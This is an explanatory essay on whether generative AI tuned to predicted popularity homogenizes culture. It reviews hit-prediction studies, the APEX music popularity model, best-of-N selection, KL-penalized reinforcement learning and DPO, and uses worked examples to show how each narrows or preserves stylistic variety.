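# Cultural homogenization when generative AI optimizes for predicted popularity

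## The claim and the terms it uses

Cultural homogenization is the process by which songs, images, texts and other works become more alike in features such as harmony, wording or theme. Generative AI is software that makes new works after training on existing ones. Developers can adjust it to produce the kind of work that a second program predicts will be popular. One concern is that if enough music and writing is made this way, new works will closely resemble those that have already succeeded.

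The idea of making art from popularity data is older than generative AI. In 1994 the Russian émigré artists Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid hired a market research firm to ask people in several countries what they liked in a painting, and then made paintings based on the answers. *Survey says …* (1997), an article in Salon by the critic Sarah Vowell, describes the American painting as a dishwasher-sized landscape with mountains, a river, some deer and George Washington. It describes the French one as the size of a television and otherwise much the same, but without Washington.

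Next, in spring 1996, the composer Dave Soldier ran a music poll on the website of the Dia Center for the Arts in New York, and about 500 visitors filled it in. According to *The People's Choice Music*, by Soldier, Komar and Melamid, the visitors wanted a love story about five minutes long, sung by low male and female voices in a rock or R&B style, at a moderate tempo and with three to ten instruments. Soldier and the lyricist Nina Mankin wrote "The Most Wanted Song" to that description. They also wrote its opposite, "The Most Unwanted Song", which lasts 22 minutes and has accordion, bagpipes, a children's choir singing about holidays, and an operatic soprano who raps about cowboys.

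Soldier announced that 72 per cent of listeners, plus or minus 12, would like the wanted song, and that fewer than 200 people on Earth would enjoy the unwanted one. The figures are a joke, but they depend on real assumptions. The 72 per cent holds only if the 500 visitors represent everybody, and Vowell pointed out that people who browse an avant-garde art foundation's website probably do not. The 200 holds only if disliking bagpipes is unrelated to disliking elevator music, so that one can multiply the odds. If one person in ten could stand each of eight such features, and the eight were unrelated, about 60 of the nearly six billion people then alive could stand them all. Tastes are in fact related, and the unwanted song became the more popular of the two. Vowell thought the wanted song sounded like most of what was on the radio, and her mind wandered so much that she needed a dozen attempts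 to hear all of it.

Soldier concluded that popular music already gave an accurate estimate of what the public wanted. Another, less favorable reading is that respondents described the music they knew, the song reproduced it, and combining features that were each popular separately did not produce something people loved.

### The four links

Komar, Melamid and Soldier polled once and composed by hand. Software can do both jobs continuously, and the claim about generative AI depends on that repetition. It is a chain of four links:

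1. A model learns from past plays, likes or sales to predict how popular a new work will be.
2. A developer tunes a generative model so that it makes works with high predictions.
3. Works that do well early attract more attention because they did well early, so small leads grow into large ones.
4. The winners become training data for the next predictor and the next generator, and the cycle starts again.

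Alexandra Xanthaki, the United Nations Special Rapporteur in the field of cultural rights, made a shorter version of this claim to the General Assembly in *Artificial intelligence and creativity* (2025). She wrote that AI promotes only the forms that will sell, and that quality falls as each generation of models trains on the average output of the one before. She states this as fact, but she supports the point about homogenized output with a written submission to her inquiry, not a measurement. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which language models reproduce present-day culture worldwide and so shape the data for their successors, but it treats the effect on cultural diversity as an open question, which seems the right starting position.

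A generative model is a program with many adjustable numbers, which are set during training so that the program can produce new examples resembling those it was trained on. A language model takes the text so far, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that this procedure already makes writing more alike, because likely continuations displace unusual ones. If so, some homogenization would happen even without a popularity score, and anyone who finds AI-made works growing more alike has to ask whether the cause is the popularity score or the model's ordinary way of generating text.

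A popularity score is a model's prediction of how many plays, likes or sales a work will get. Husain and Herremans (2026), in *APEX*, built one for AI-made music. They collected songs from Suno and Udio, which generate songs from typed requests, along with each song's play and like counts. They ranked the songs and converted each rank into a score from 0 to 100 along a steep curve. A song at the 80th percentile gets 50 and a song in the middle gets only about 12, so the scale mostly separates hits from near-hits. They then trained a neural network on about 211,000 of the songs to estimate the scores from the sound alone. Its estimates match the real figures only loosely, but Husain and Herremans suggest that developers could use such a score to tune other models, which is the step from link one to link two.

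First training, or pre-training, adjusts a model to match the patterns in an enormous body of material. A model that did this perfectly would produce rare styles as often as they occur in the material, so there is reason to doubt that prediction alone must erase them. Tuning comes afterwards, and the form relevant to this claim adjusts the model to raise a number called the reward. A high average reward does not require variety. If one kind of song scores best, a model that makes only that kind earns a higher average reward than a model that makes many kinds.

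Meta has carried out both steps on a large scale for advertisements. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, began with a language model that had already learned to imitate a set of curated ads. They used Facebook's records of advertisers who had tried several wordings of the same ad with the same picture and audience. In each pair of wordings, they marked the one with more clicks per view as better, then trained a reward model to tell better from worse. Finally, they trained the language model to write ad text that the reward model scored highly. The training also penalized drifting too far from the starting model, which limits how narrow the output can become.

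In music, the evidence for link two is close but not exact. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a song generator tuned with reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of recordings, judged for musicality, accuracy of the lyrics and fit to the request. These choices reflect annotators' preferences, not play counts. Husain and Herremans have a score based on plays but did not tune a generator with it.

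Links three and four involve the public. The Music Lab experiments of the 2000s are the best-known evidence that visible early success leads to more success. On retraining, Jiang and colleagues completed the loop only once, using past results, and they name training on the performance of AI-written ads as a next step. They also mention a possible trade-off between how well ads perform and how creative they are. Link four can also operate through people, as Sourati and colleagues describe writers who rely on language models and adopt the models' habits, so that even new human writing reflects some of the old output.

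### Homogenization and concentration

People who complain about sameness may mean either homogenization or concentration. Homogenization means that works become more alike, while concentration means that attention or sales gather on a few works, whether or not those works are alike.

Homogenization is different from concentration of attention. If one song in a catalogue of a thousand dissimilar songs gets every play, attention is completely concentrated, but the catalogue is as varied as it was before. Homogenization can also be nearly complete without any concentration, as when a thousand songs differ by only a few notes and each gets the same number of plays.

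By itself, link three of the chain produces only concentration. It leads to homogenization when people or training processes copy the winners, which happens in links two and four. A chart on which five acts hold most of the places is therefore weak evidence that music is becoming more alike, though people often cite such charts to show this.

A claim of homogenization also has to specify which features are becoming more alike. Burtch, in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), found that after ChatGPT's release programmers quickly converged on 42 as their "random seed", an arbitrary number that makes random steps repeatable. On his evidence, how programmers expressed and assembled their solutions could become standard without their strategies necessarily narrowing. Songs could likewise share a vocal sound but differ in melody, or the reverse. Measuring similarity is also difficult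 because a common score, embedding cosine, is affected by text length, as *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports.

### Counting variety

Output diversity is how much the works produced differ from one another. What counts as a difference depends on the purpose. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) ask whether a user would see two responses as meaningfully different, in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*. For a story, that means a different plot, setting or point of view, not just new vocabulary on the same plot.

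Consumption diversity is how much the works people actually hear, see or read differ from one another. It can be low while output diversity is high, because nobody gets through the whole catalogue. The United Nations (2024) noted that a handful of platforms now control public access to a massive amount of content, and raised the problem of finding local and national works among it.

Consumption diversity can also be individual or collective, and one can be high while the other is low. Suppose four listeners each play only one of four styles, and no two play the same one. Individual diversity is then as low as possible, and collective diversity is as high as possible. If all four listeners instead play all four styles equally, collective diversity is unchanged, but each person hears four times as many styles.

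To put a number on any of these, one can borrow from ecologists, who have the same problem with species. The effective number of styles is the number of equally common styles that would be just as diverse as the uneven mixture one actually has. Jost and González-Oreja, in *Midiendo la diversidad biológica*, give the formula as the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

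where $p_i$ is the share of style $i$. Suppose four styles have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the songs. The entropy is about 1.28, and its exponential is about 3.6. With equal shares the answer would be exactly 4. If one style had 97 per cent and the other three had 1 per cent each, it would be about 1.2, although a simple count would still find four styles.

The usefulness of $D$ depends on the list of styles. Someone has to decide where soft rock ends and country begins, and finer divisions give a higher $D$. The formula also treats any two styles as wholly different, so replacing jazz with a near-copy of pop would leave $D$ unchanged.

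### Whether a loss of variety is a harm

The official case for cultural diversity predates generative AI. UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity* (2001) compares cultural diversity to biodiversity, states that it widens the range of options open to everyone, and adds that market forces alone cannot preserve it. The declaration records what governments agreed to value, and it offers no argument for the comparison with biodiversity.

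Xanthaki argues that people who encounter a narrower range of works become less able to compare them and to appreciate differences in quality, and so lose some of their freedom to know and to choose. Sourati and colleagues give a different reason for concern. The research they review finds that groups solve problems better when their members think and express themselves differently, so a shared style of writing and reasoning could make a society less capable. Their argument is about language and thought, and applying it to pop choruses requires a further inference. Testing Xanthaki's argument would also require measuring what one person hears, while testing theirs would require measuring differences between people.

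One serious reply is that shared hits have value of their own. A song that everybody knows gives strangers something to sing together, and part of the pleasure of a hit is that other people have heard it too. This is a good defence of concentration but a much weaker defence of homogenization, since millions of people can share one very strange song. Another is that people sometimes want sameness. Jain and colleagues make this point with questions that have one correct answer, and it might also apply to dancers who need records with a steady beat.

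The other reply is that tuning may give people more of what they like. Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to the tuned model or to the one that only imitated curated ads. Over ten weeks, the share of views that led to a click was 6.7 per cent higher with the tuned model, or roughly 3.3 clicks per hundred views instead of 3.1. But a click is a weak sign of liking, and the experiment did not measure how varied the ads were or how Facebook's users felt about the mix. Jiang and colleagues list the diversity of ads on the platform as something future work should take into account.

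That gap is hard to close with a better popularity score, because such a score rates works one at a time and variety is a property of a collection. Suppose a hundred listeners each play only their favourite style, and the four styles have the earlier shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. A new song in the first style has the highest expected plays, so a generator tuned to expected plays makes that style every time. The effective number of styles on offer drops from 3.6 to 1, and sixty listeners get nothing they want. The other forty do not gain much, since the tenth song in their style competes with the other nine for the same hours of listening. In this example, each song had the highest expected plays when it was made, but the listeners as a whole are worse off. A rival producer could make money from the neglected sixty, which is one reason to doubt that the chain would run unopposed.

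## How well popularity can be predicted

The example of the hundred listeners assumed that the developer knew how many plays each new song would get. A real developer has to estimate that number, usually from the sound alone and before anyone has heard the song.

A hit predictor is trained on a collection of past songs, each with a description and a label that records how well it did. Older systems describe a song with audio features chosen in advance, such as tempo or loudness. Newer ones mostly use an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network trained on a large body of music computes for any recording. Nobody chose what each number should mean, but similar recordings get similar lists. The label can be entry to a chart, the highest position reached, or a count of plays or likes. Training adjusts the predictor until its outputs come close to the labels. The developer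 then tests it on songs left out of the training, because a flexible model can memorise the songs it has seen. Vötter, Mayerl and colleagues (2021) noted in *Novel Datasets for Evaluating Song Popularity Prediction Tasks* that most of the collections researchers use are not public, so outsiders often cannot compare predictors.

### Hit Song Science

The Barcelona company Polyphonic HMI began selling hit prediction in the early 2000s under the name Hit Song Science. According to The Register's *Spaniards develop chart-topping program* (2005), its software compared 20 elements of a song, including melody, tempo and chord progression, with 30 years of Billboard hit singles. The company said it had predicted the success of Norah Jones and Maroon 5, but two correct predictions are little evidence of accuracy without knowing how many of its other predicted hits failed.

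Dhanaraj and Logan (2005), in *Automatic Prediction of Hit Songs*, ran an early academic test on about 1,700 songs, 91 of which had reached number one in the United States, Britain or Australia. They measured the ROC area, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen hit above a randomly chosen other song. Guessing gives 0.5, and they got 0.66 from the sound, 0.68 from the lyrics and 0.69 from both. The lyrics helped mostly by identifying songs that were less likely to be hits, such as those with the vocabulary of heavy metal or of peaceful New Age music, so the lyrics model had probably learned, to a large extent, which genres do not top charts.

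Three years later, Pachet and Roy (2008), in *Hit Song Science is Not yet a Science*, tried the same thing with 32,978 songs. Trained listeners at the company HiFind had tagged each song with hundreds of labels, including low, medium or high popularity. Pachet and Roy tested general audio measurements, Sony's own measurements designed for popular music, and all the human tags except popularity. On a scale where 100 is perfect, random guessing scored 3 at picking out the highly popular songs, and the three kinds of description scored 3 or 4. They did a little better on the least popular songs, scoring 35 to 41 against 27 for guessing, but a model given only how often each letter of the alphabet occurred in the title scored 32. The method itself was sound, since the Sony measurements scored 48 at recognising songs tagged "nostalgic", against 6 for guessing. Pachet and Roy concluded that the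 usual features were not informative enough, and left open whether better ones might be.

Some of the more hopeful results since then come from easier tasks. A University of Bristol team tried to distinguish British singles that reached the top five from those that peaked between 30 and 40. This left out the songs that peaked in between and the much larger number that never charted.

In *Musical trends and predictability of success in contemporary songs*, Interiano, Kazemi and colleagues (2018) analysed more than 500,000 songs released in Britain between 1985 and 2015, including songs that did not chart. They counted a song as a success if it entered the top 100. Software rated each recording's mood, danceability, timbre and genre. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees, on songs from earlier years and tested them on songs from 2014. With the musical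 descriptions alone, the best models were right about 74 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to about 85 per cent when the models also used whether the artist had charted in the previous five years. Such artists made 51 to 68 per cent of the charting songs in any year, and never more than 2 per cent of the others.

Interiano and colleagues measured the 74 per cent accuracy on equal numbers of charting and non-charting songs, but their full data for 2014 had 526 charting songs and 13,592 others. If the model makes mistakes equally often on both kinds, it would flag about 390 of the charting songs in that full set and about 3,500 of the others, so only about one flagged song in ten would be a hit. That is still nearly three times the rate from picking at random, and a record company might pay for it, but it falls well short of knowing what makes a hit.

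A model trained only on 2013 data did about as well as one trained on all the years back to 1985. Interiano and colleagues take this as a sign that musical fashion is short-lived. If so, anyone running a popularity predictor has to keep retraining it on the latest hits.

### The 97 per cent result

The most impressive figure comes from *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning* (Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak, 2023). The researchers played 24 recent songs, 13 hits and 11 flops, to 33 people wearing heart-rate sensors. A streaming service chose the songs, so the researchers could not pick convenient ones. Commercial software converted the heart data into a measure called immersion, which is supposed to combine attention and emotional response. Scientific American reported that Zak co-founded the company behind the software and that the study does not explain how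 the conversion works.

An ordinary statistical model using two measures derived from this data identified hits with 69 per cent accuracy. Since 24 songs are too few for machine learning, Merritt and colleagues then generated 10,000 artificial rows of data with the same statistical properties as the real ones. They trained a combination of models on half of these rows, tested it on the other half, and reported 97.2 per cent accuracy.

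All 10,000 rows descend from the same 24 songs, so a test row will usually have a close relative among the rows the model has stored. Nearly all the weight in the combined model went to a nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a row by looking up the most similar stored rows. The method can therefore get the answer right without having learned anything about hits. This error is called data leakage. Researchers at Princeton University repeated the analysis with the test data kept properly separate and found accuracy little better than random. When they used the artificial data as the study had, they reached 100 per cent. Merritt and colleagues had warned that, without an outside set of songs to test on, their model might have overfitted.

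In the same study, how much listeners liked songs they already knew was correlated with how often people streamed those songs. Listeners rated unfamiliar hits 4.49 out of 10 on average and unfamiliar flops 4.48. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people like hits partly because they have heard them often.

### What the label contains

A song's play count depends on its exposure as well as its appeal. The clearest example is the artist's fame, although fame comes partly from earlier songs that people liked, so the star effect in the British data is not entirely separate from the music. Promotion also increases exposure. Interiano and colleagues cite a study of Japanese hits, which stayed on the charts longer if the artist was famous or the song had a tie-in with other media. Pessa, Flores and colleagues (2026) cite similar evidence in *Charting the life of Billboard hits through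 memory, turnover, and predictability* that production companies and marketing campaigns affect the success of K-pop songs. Time of year matters too. Pessa and colleagues found that 43 songs had entered the Billboard Hot 100 six or more times, and 28 of those had Christmas-related titles. Luck in the first days after release also affects the count.

A predictor trained on sound has no data on marketing budgets, but its scores can still reflect them. If well-funded songs tend to share a polished vocal sound, the predictor will give songs with that sound high scores, whether or not listeners care about it. *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* (2025) makes the general point that its own models measure which features go along with success, not which changes would cause it. This hardly matters to someone choosing among finished songs, but it matters a lot to someone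 who hopes to make a song successful by giving it those features, because a song with a polished vocal sound won't necessarily have the advertising that helped the others succeed.

Models that use a song's early results can predict its success very accurately, but they don't help a songwriter. *Prediction of Spotify Chart Success Using Audio and Streaming Features* (Cabansag and Ntegeka, 2025) reported accuracy of about 97 per cent with models that could use stream counts and chart history as well as sound. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) describes this kind of approach as peeking, because it predicts that something will succeed tomorrow from its success today. Such predictions can help a label decide where to spend its promotion money next week. A generator making a new song has no early results to use, so only prediction before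 release counts for the second link of the chain.

### How predictable success could ever be

Martin and colleagues asked whether predictions before release are poor because of flaws in the models or because success is partly random. They took 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites and tried to predict how often other people would retweet each one. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for, which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect prediction.

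Information about the content alone gave an R² well below 0.05, even when it included how earlier tweets of the same link had done. Basic facts about the person tweeting, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2. Adding the success of that person's earlier tweets raised it to 0.42, and to 0.48 on the subset of tweets for which every kind of information was available. The person's past success alone predicted almost as well as all the information together. As with the British charts, information about the creator improved predictions more than information about the content.

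They then built an artificial network of seven million accounts, in which links spread from person to person like an infection. They could release the same link from the same account a thousand times, so any difference in outcome was due to chance. When every link was equally contagious, a predictor with perfect information reached an R² of 0.93. When contagiousness varied by only 15 per cent from link to link, the best possible R² fell to 0.60, even though the predictor knew exactly how contagious each link was. This is probably because more contagious links produce larger cascades, and large cascades vary most in size. Errors in estimating contagiousness lowered R² further.

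The R² of 0.60 comes from a simplified network, and I would not apply it to songs. Martin and colleagues also point out that R² is sensitive to a few very large outcomes. Predicting ranks would avoid some of that problem. The more robust finding is that a better model cannot remove all of the error.

Newer work is in line with this. *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (2026) describes a model that looks for Reddit posts matching current trends. The model had the most trouble recognising popular posts that spread because of a community's in-jokes, outrage, or readers seeing themselves in them. Pessa and colleagues measured how evenly the weekly moves of songs on the Hot 100 divide between up, down and no change. On a scale where 1 means all three are equally likely, songs averaged 0.82, so even a song's direction next week is quite uncertain.

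### APEX

AI-made songs offer a cleaner test because most have no famous artist or record label behind them, though a platform's own lists and a creator's followers can still boost a song. APEX, a model by Husain and Herremans, estimates play and like scores for songs from Suno and Udio.

They began with about 248,000 songs, having removed those that nobody had played and those released in the last two weeks before the data were collected. They trained on 85 per cent of these, roughly 10,000 hours of audio, and kept about 25,000 for testing. An existing network called MERT, which had learned to represent music without any popularity data, turned each 30-second stretch of a song into an embedding. A much smaller network then learned to estimate the scores from the embeddings. Using percentile ranks stops a few enormous hits from dominating the training, and the steep curve that turns a song's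 rank $p$ into its score $s$ is:

$$s = 100\left(\frac{p}{100}\right)^{3.106}$$

On the test songs, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was about 0.35 for plays and 0.41 for likes. Husain and Herremans tried 24 versions of the model, and all came within a few hundredths of these figures. This suggests that the embeddings or the play counts limit the accuracy, and that rearranging the small network will not overcome that limit.

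They also trained APEX to estimate five aesthetic qualities, including coherence and memorability, with correlations of up to 0.75. The comparison with popularity favors aesthetics because the aesthetic labels came from another model that had rated the same recordings, so they contained only information already in the sound. Learning the aesthetic scores alongside the popularity scores did not improve the popularity estimates.

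Husain and Herremans also tested the scores against 1,259 votes from Music Arena, a website where people hear two songs that different systems made from the same request and vote for one. The songs came from eleven systems that were not in APEX's training data. Picking the song with more predicted plays as the winner gave an ROC area of 0.557, and using predicted likes gave 0.518, where chance is 0.5. A classifier trained on some of the votes to combine all the APEX scores, including the aesthetic ones, reached 0.642 on the rest. It did better on instrumentals (0.686) than on songs with vocals (0.560), which Husain and Herremans attribute to flaws in AI-generated singing.

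A score learned from play counts predicts what people prefer in a direct comparison, but only weakly on its own. Husain and Herremans nevertheless mention it as a possible reward for tuning generators through direct preference optimization or reinforcement learning.

### A weak score still selects strongly

A predictor with a correlation of 0.35 explains only about 12 per cent of the variance in the scores (0.35 squared). But a developer who uses it to choose among many candidates gains much more than that figure suggests.

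Suppose a generator makes 100 songs and the developer releases only the one with the highest predicted score. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the highest of 100 lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The song's actual score should then be above average by that amount times the correlation:

$$0.35 \times 2.5 \approx 0.9 \text{ standard deviations}$$

If actual scores are also normal, a song at that level scores higher than about 81 per cent of all songs. A perfect predictor would have gained 2.5 standard deviations, so one that explains 12 per cent of the variance achieves 35 per cent of the possible gain. These figures are approximate because the APEX scores are skewed.

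Candidates cost little to generate, and more of them make up for a poor predictor:

| Songs generated for each one released | Average top prediction (standard deviations) | Expected gain in actual score at correlation 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.3 |

Choosing from 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the expected popularity of the pick about as much as increasing the correlation between predicted and actual popularity from 0.35 to 0.54. No one predicting the popularity of AI-made songs from their audio has come close to a correlation of 0.54.

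A little under one in five songs chosen from 100 candidates would still do worse than the average song. The developer can lose money on individual releases and still profit over many of them.

Selection reduces variety by the same amount however well the score predicts popularity. The chosen song scores 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the chosen songs' scores are spread only about 43 per cent as widely as the candidates'. The released songs will therefore have a lot of whatever raises the score. A developer who relied on Pachet and Roy's letter-counting model would gain almost no popularity but would still release songs whose titles were full of the same few letters.

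A bad predictor therefore doesn't prevent homogenization, and may be worse than a good one, because it narrows the music while giving listeners little in return. How much it narrows the music depends on what kinds of song score highly. Two songs can get the same score for quite different reasons, and if the predictor gives many kinds of song high scores, choosing the top one each time can still leave a varied catalogue.

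## Tuning a generative model to a popularity score

Besides picking one song from many finished candidates, a developer can change the generator or its inputs so that high-scoring songs come out more often. The methods differ mainly in how they limit how strongly they optimize for the score.

### Keeping the best of N

Best-of-N selection releases only the highest-scoring of N candidates, as the developer in the earlier calculation did with N equal to 100. To see its effect on variety, suppose a generator makes the four styles of the earlier example, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the predictor scores every song in those styles 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 respectively. A song in the first style is released unless all N candidates come from the other three, so the first style's share of the released songs is $1 - 0.6^N$. That is 64 per cent with two candidates, 87 per cent with four,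 and more than 99 per cent with ten. The effective number of styles falls from 3.6 without selection to 2.4 with two candidates and 1.5 with four.

Only the order of the scores matters here. Scores of 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would lead to the same releases, so a predictor that gives four styles nearly equal scores narrows the output as much as one that gives them very different scores. The effect is weaker with real predictors because they also give different scores to songs within a style, so a strong jazz song can outscore a weak pop song.

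In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a scoring model of the same name on about 17,500 pairs of clips that people had compared, most of them AI-made. On new pairs, the model picked the clip people preferred 71 per cent of the time. They then gave 100 requests to each of four music generators and kept the highest-scoring of up to 32 candidates per request. The average score of the clips they kept rose with every doubling of the number of candidates, though by less and less towards the end.

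For two of the four generators, the winners out of 32 were less like a reference set of 706 human-made tracks than the winners out of 8 or 16, though still closer to it than unselected clips. Kim and colleagues ruled out mode collapse as the cause because the average distance between the 100 winners was 39 per cent larger than with no selection for one of these generators and 66 per cent larger for the other. For the remaining two generators, the distance changed by less than 10 per cent. The researchers concluded that the winners had drifted away from the reference music without becoming more alike.

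This is evidence against the simple version of the worry, but it covers only variety across requests, since each of the 100 winners answered a different one. The winners also matched their requests better than unselected clips did, which would by itself make them differ more from one another. Winners for the same request could still have grown more alike, as the four-style example predicts.

### Giving the score to the model as an input

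A generator can also learn what high-scoring music sounds like. The developer scores every clip in the training data and gives the model each clip's score along with its text description. After training, the user or the developer can request a high score the same way they would request a piano.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards*, tuned a text-to-music model using TuneJury scores on about 535,000 ten-second clips. They tested five ways of feeding in the score, and the correlation between the requested score and the resulting clip's score ranged from 0.44 to 0.52. For their final system they requested a score of 5, although no training clip had scored above 2.76. They left why such a request works to later research.

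Kim and colleagues also found that TuneJury tends to score music with vocals higher, and that a generator trained on its scores for full recordings added voice-like sounds to instrumental music. Scoring only the instrumental part of each recording reduced the problem a good deal, but they still ran every finished clip through voice-removal software three times.

In *MR-FLOWDPO*, Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote the scores into the text prompt, in phrases such as "Audio quality is 8.24". One of their comparison models was trained on such prompts and had no other tuning. Its predicted production quality was 8.25 out of 10, against 7.08 for the same kind of model without the scores. But its Fréchet audio distance rose from 2.70 to 8.73. This distance measures how much the overall statistics of a set of generated clips differ from those of a reference set.

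Conditioning does not remove anything from the model. In the four-style example, a perfectly trained model would make only the first style when asked for a score of 1, but it would still make the third when asked for 0.3. Variety then depends on who sets the score. If the developer fixes it at the maximum for everyone, the output is about as narrow as with the other methods.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

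In reinforcement learning, the model makes a batch of works, the predictor scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring works more probable. According to *DiverseGRPO* (2025), a paper on image generators, the model eventually produces only the dominant high-reward kind of image if nothing counteracts this.

The usual opposition is a KL penalty. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the starting model makes work $x$, $q(x)$ the probability that the tuned model makes it, and $r(x)$ its reward. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

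$$J(q) = \sum_x q(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the tuned one moves away. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best possible tuned model is

$$p^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

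where $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the formula for $r(x)$ and put the result into $J$, which turns into

$$J(q) = \beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta \sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p^*(x)}$$

The first term does not depend on $q$. The second is again a divergence, so it costs nothing only when $q$ equals $p^*$.

Tuning therefore multiplies the probability of each work by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With the four styles and $\beta = 0.25$, the multipliers are 54.6, 11.0, 3.3 and 1. Applied to 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, they give shares of about 84, 13, 3 and 0.4 per cent, and the effective number of styles falls from 3.6 to 1.7. A larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to where it started:

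| $\beta$ | Shares of the four styles (per cent) | Effective number of styles | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 3.6 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 54 / 27 / 13 / 5 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 67 / 23 / 8 / 2 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 84 / 13 / 3 / 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 98.6 / 1.4 / 0.05 / 0.001 | 1.1 | 0.99 |

Unlike in best-of-N selection, the size of the gaps between scores matters in tuning. With scores of 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, tuning at $\beta = 0.25$ would change each style's share by less than two percentage points. Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and comparing $\beta$ values across papers is of little use.

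Tuning never removes a style completely, but it can make one very rare. In a catalogue of 10,000 songs, the fourth style falls from 1,000 songs to about 39 at $\beta = 0.25$. Whether tuning reduces variety depends largely on whether the score favours the styles the model already makes most. If the scores were reversed, with the rarest style scoring 1 and the most common 0, tuning at $\beta = 1$ would raise the effective number of styles from 3.6 to almost 4.

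Generators usually respond to a request, and the formula applies to each request separately. When someone asks for jazz, nearly everything the starting model would make is jazz, so the reward mainly affects which kind of jazz they get. A request for "something for a rainy afternoon" leaves the style open, so the reward can determine it.

The formula describes the end point of training, and developers often stop well before that. In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) show how much the stopping point can matter. They took a small model that writes piano music as a sequence of notes and turned its output into sound with a sampled piano. The reward was the enjoyment predicted by Meta Audiobox Aesthetics, a model trained on people's ratings of ten-second clips. At each step the generator made eight clips for each of eight prompts, and training favoured the clips that scored better than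 others for the same prompt. The 200 training steps, with a KL penalty, took 50 minutes on one graphics card.

Fourteen people from a university computer science department then rated ten-second excerpts without knowing which model had made them. The tuned model's excerpts scored 1.22 points higher than the original model's on a scale of 1 to 10. The tuned model wrote more notes, used a wider range of pitches and loudness, and left fewer beats empty, so at this stage tuning had made the typical clip more varied within itself. Some of the gain in ratings probably came from fixing failures, since the original model sometimes wrote very little. Four of its excerpts were silent, and Jonason and colleagues removed those from the analysis.

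Jonason and colleagues then ran 1,000 training steps, first with the penalty and then without it. Predicted enjoyment rose further. To check variety, they averaged the notes of 1,000 outputs from each model. The average is a blur if the outputs differ, but shows a pattern if the model keeps putting the same notes in the same places. The longer training produced clear patterns, especially without the penalty. The researchers give no number for the loss of variety, and the 14 listeners had heard only the model tuned for 200 steps. Even that model's output often had higher predicted enjoyment than recordings by Oscar Peterson and Keith Jarrett, which the researchers attribute to the limits of the predictor.

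Meta's tool for writing advertisements used the same kind of penalized objective, but Jiang and colleagues added a penalty for length because the model tended to write ads that were too long. Developers can correct this once they notice it, but it is harder to notice that the ads all tend to sound alike when reading them one at a time.

### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, aims for the same end point without a reward during training. It uses pairs of works in which one is marked as better. Rearranging the formula for $p^*$ gives

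$$r(x) = \beta \ln\frac{p^*(x)}{p(x)} + \text{constant}$$

so the difference in reward between two works equals $\beta$ times the difference in how far tuning has raised their log-probabilities. DPO puts this expression in place of the reward in a standard formula for the chance that a person prefers one work to another, and then adjusts the generator until it accounts for the marked choices. The starting model is still in the formula, so DPO contains a KL penalty even though nobody adds one as a separate term.

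Ziv and colleagues tuned two music generators with DPO. They generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 text descriptions and automatically scored each clip for match to the text, production quality and musical consistency. They paired two clips only when one beat the other by a wide margin on one score and by at least a typical margin on the other two. This gave them 90,000 pairs.

The results for the larger generator, which has about a billion adjustable numbers, were:

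| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted production quality (1–10) | 7.13 | 8.26 |
| Predicted enjoyment (1–10) | 6.69 | 7.72 |
| Match to the text | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Variation in tempo within a clip | 8.01 | 6.11 |
| Distance from reference music (FAD) | 4.96 | 11.26 |

Professional annotators compared the two versions on 100 requests and preferred the tuned one, even though it was less like the reference music. Overall, its share of wins was about 17 percentage points higher than its share of losses, and for audio quality the lead was 43 points.

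A set of clips can move away from the reference because it is less varied, but also because it is cleaner or has steadier rhythm, so the rise in FAD does not measure lost variety. A varied set of polished recordings would be far from a reference set full of rough ones. In a separate comparison, Ziv and colleagues used held-out tracks from a high-quality instrumental collection as the reference for the smaller generator, and FAD still rose from 0.78 to 1.76. But when they dropped the strict rule for forming pairs, production quality improved from 7.58 to 7.99 while FAD stayed near its starting value, so scores can improve without drift, at least for modest gains.

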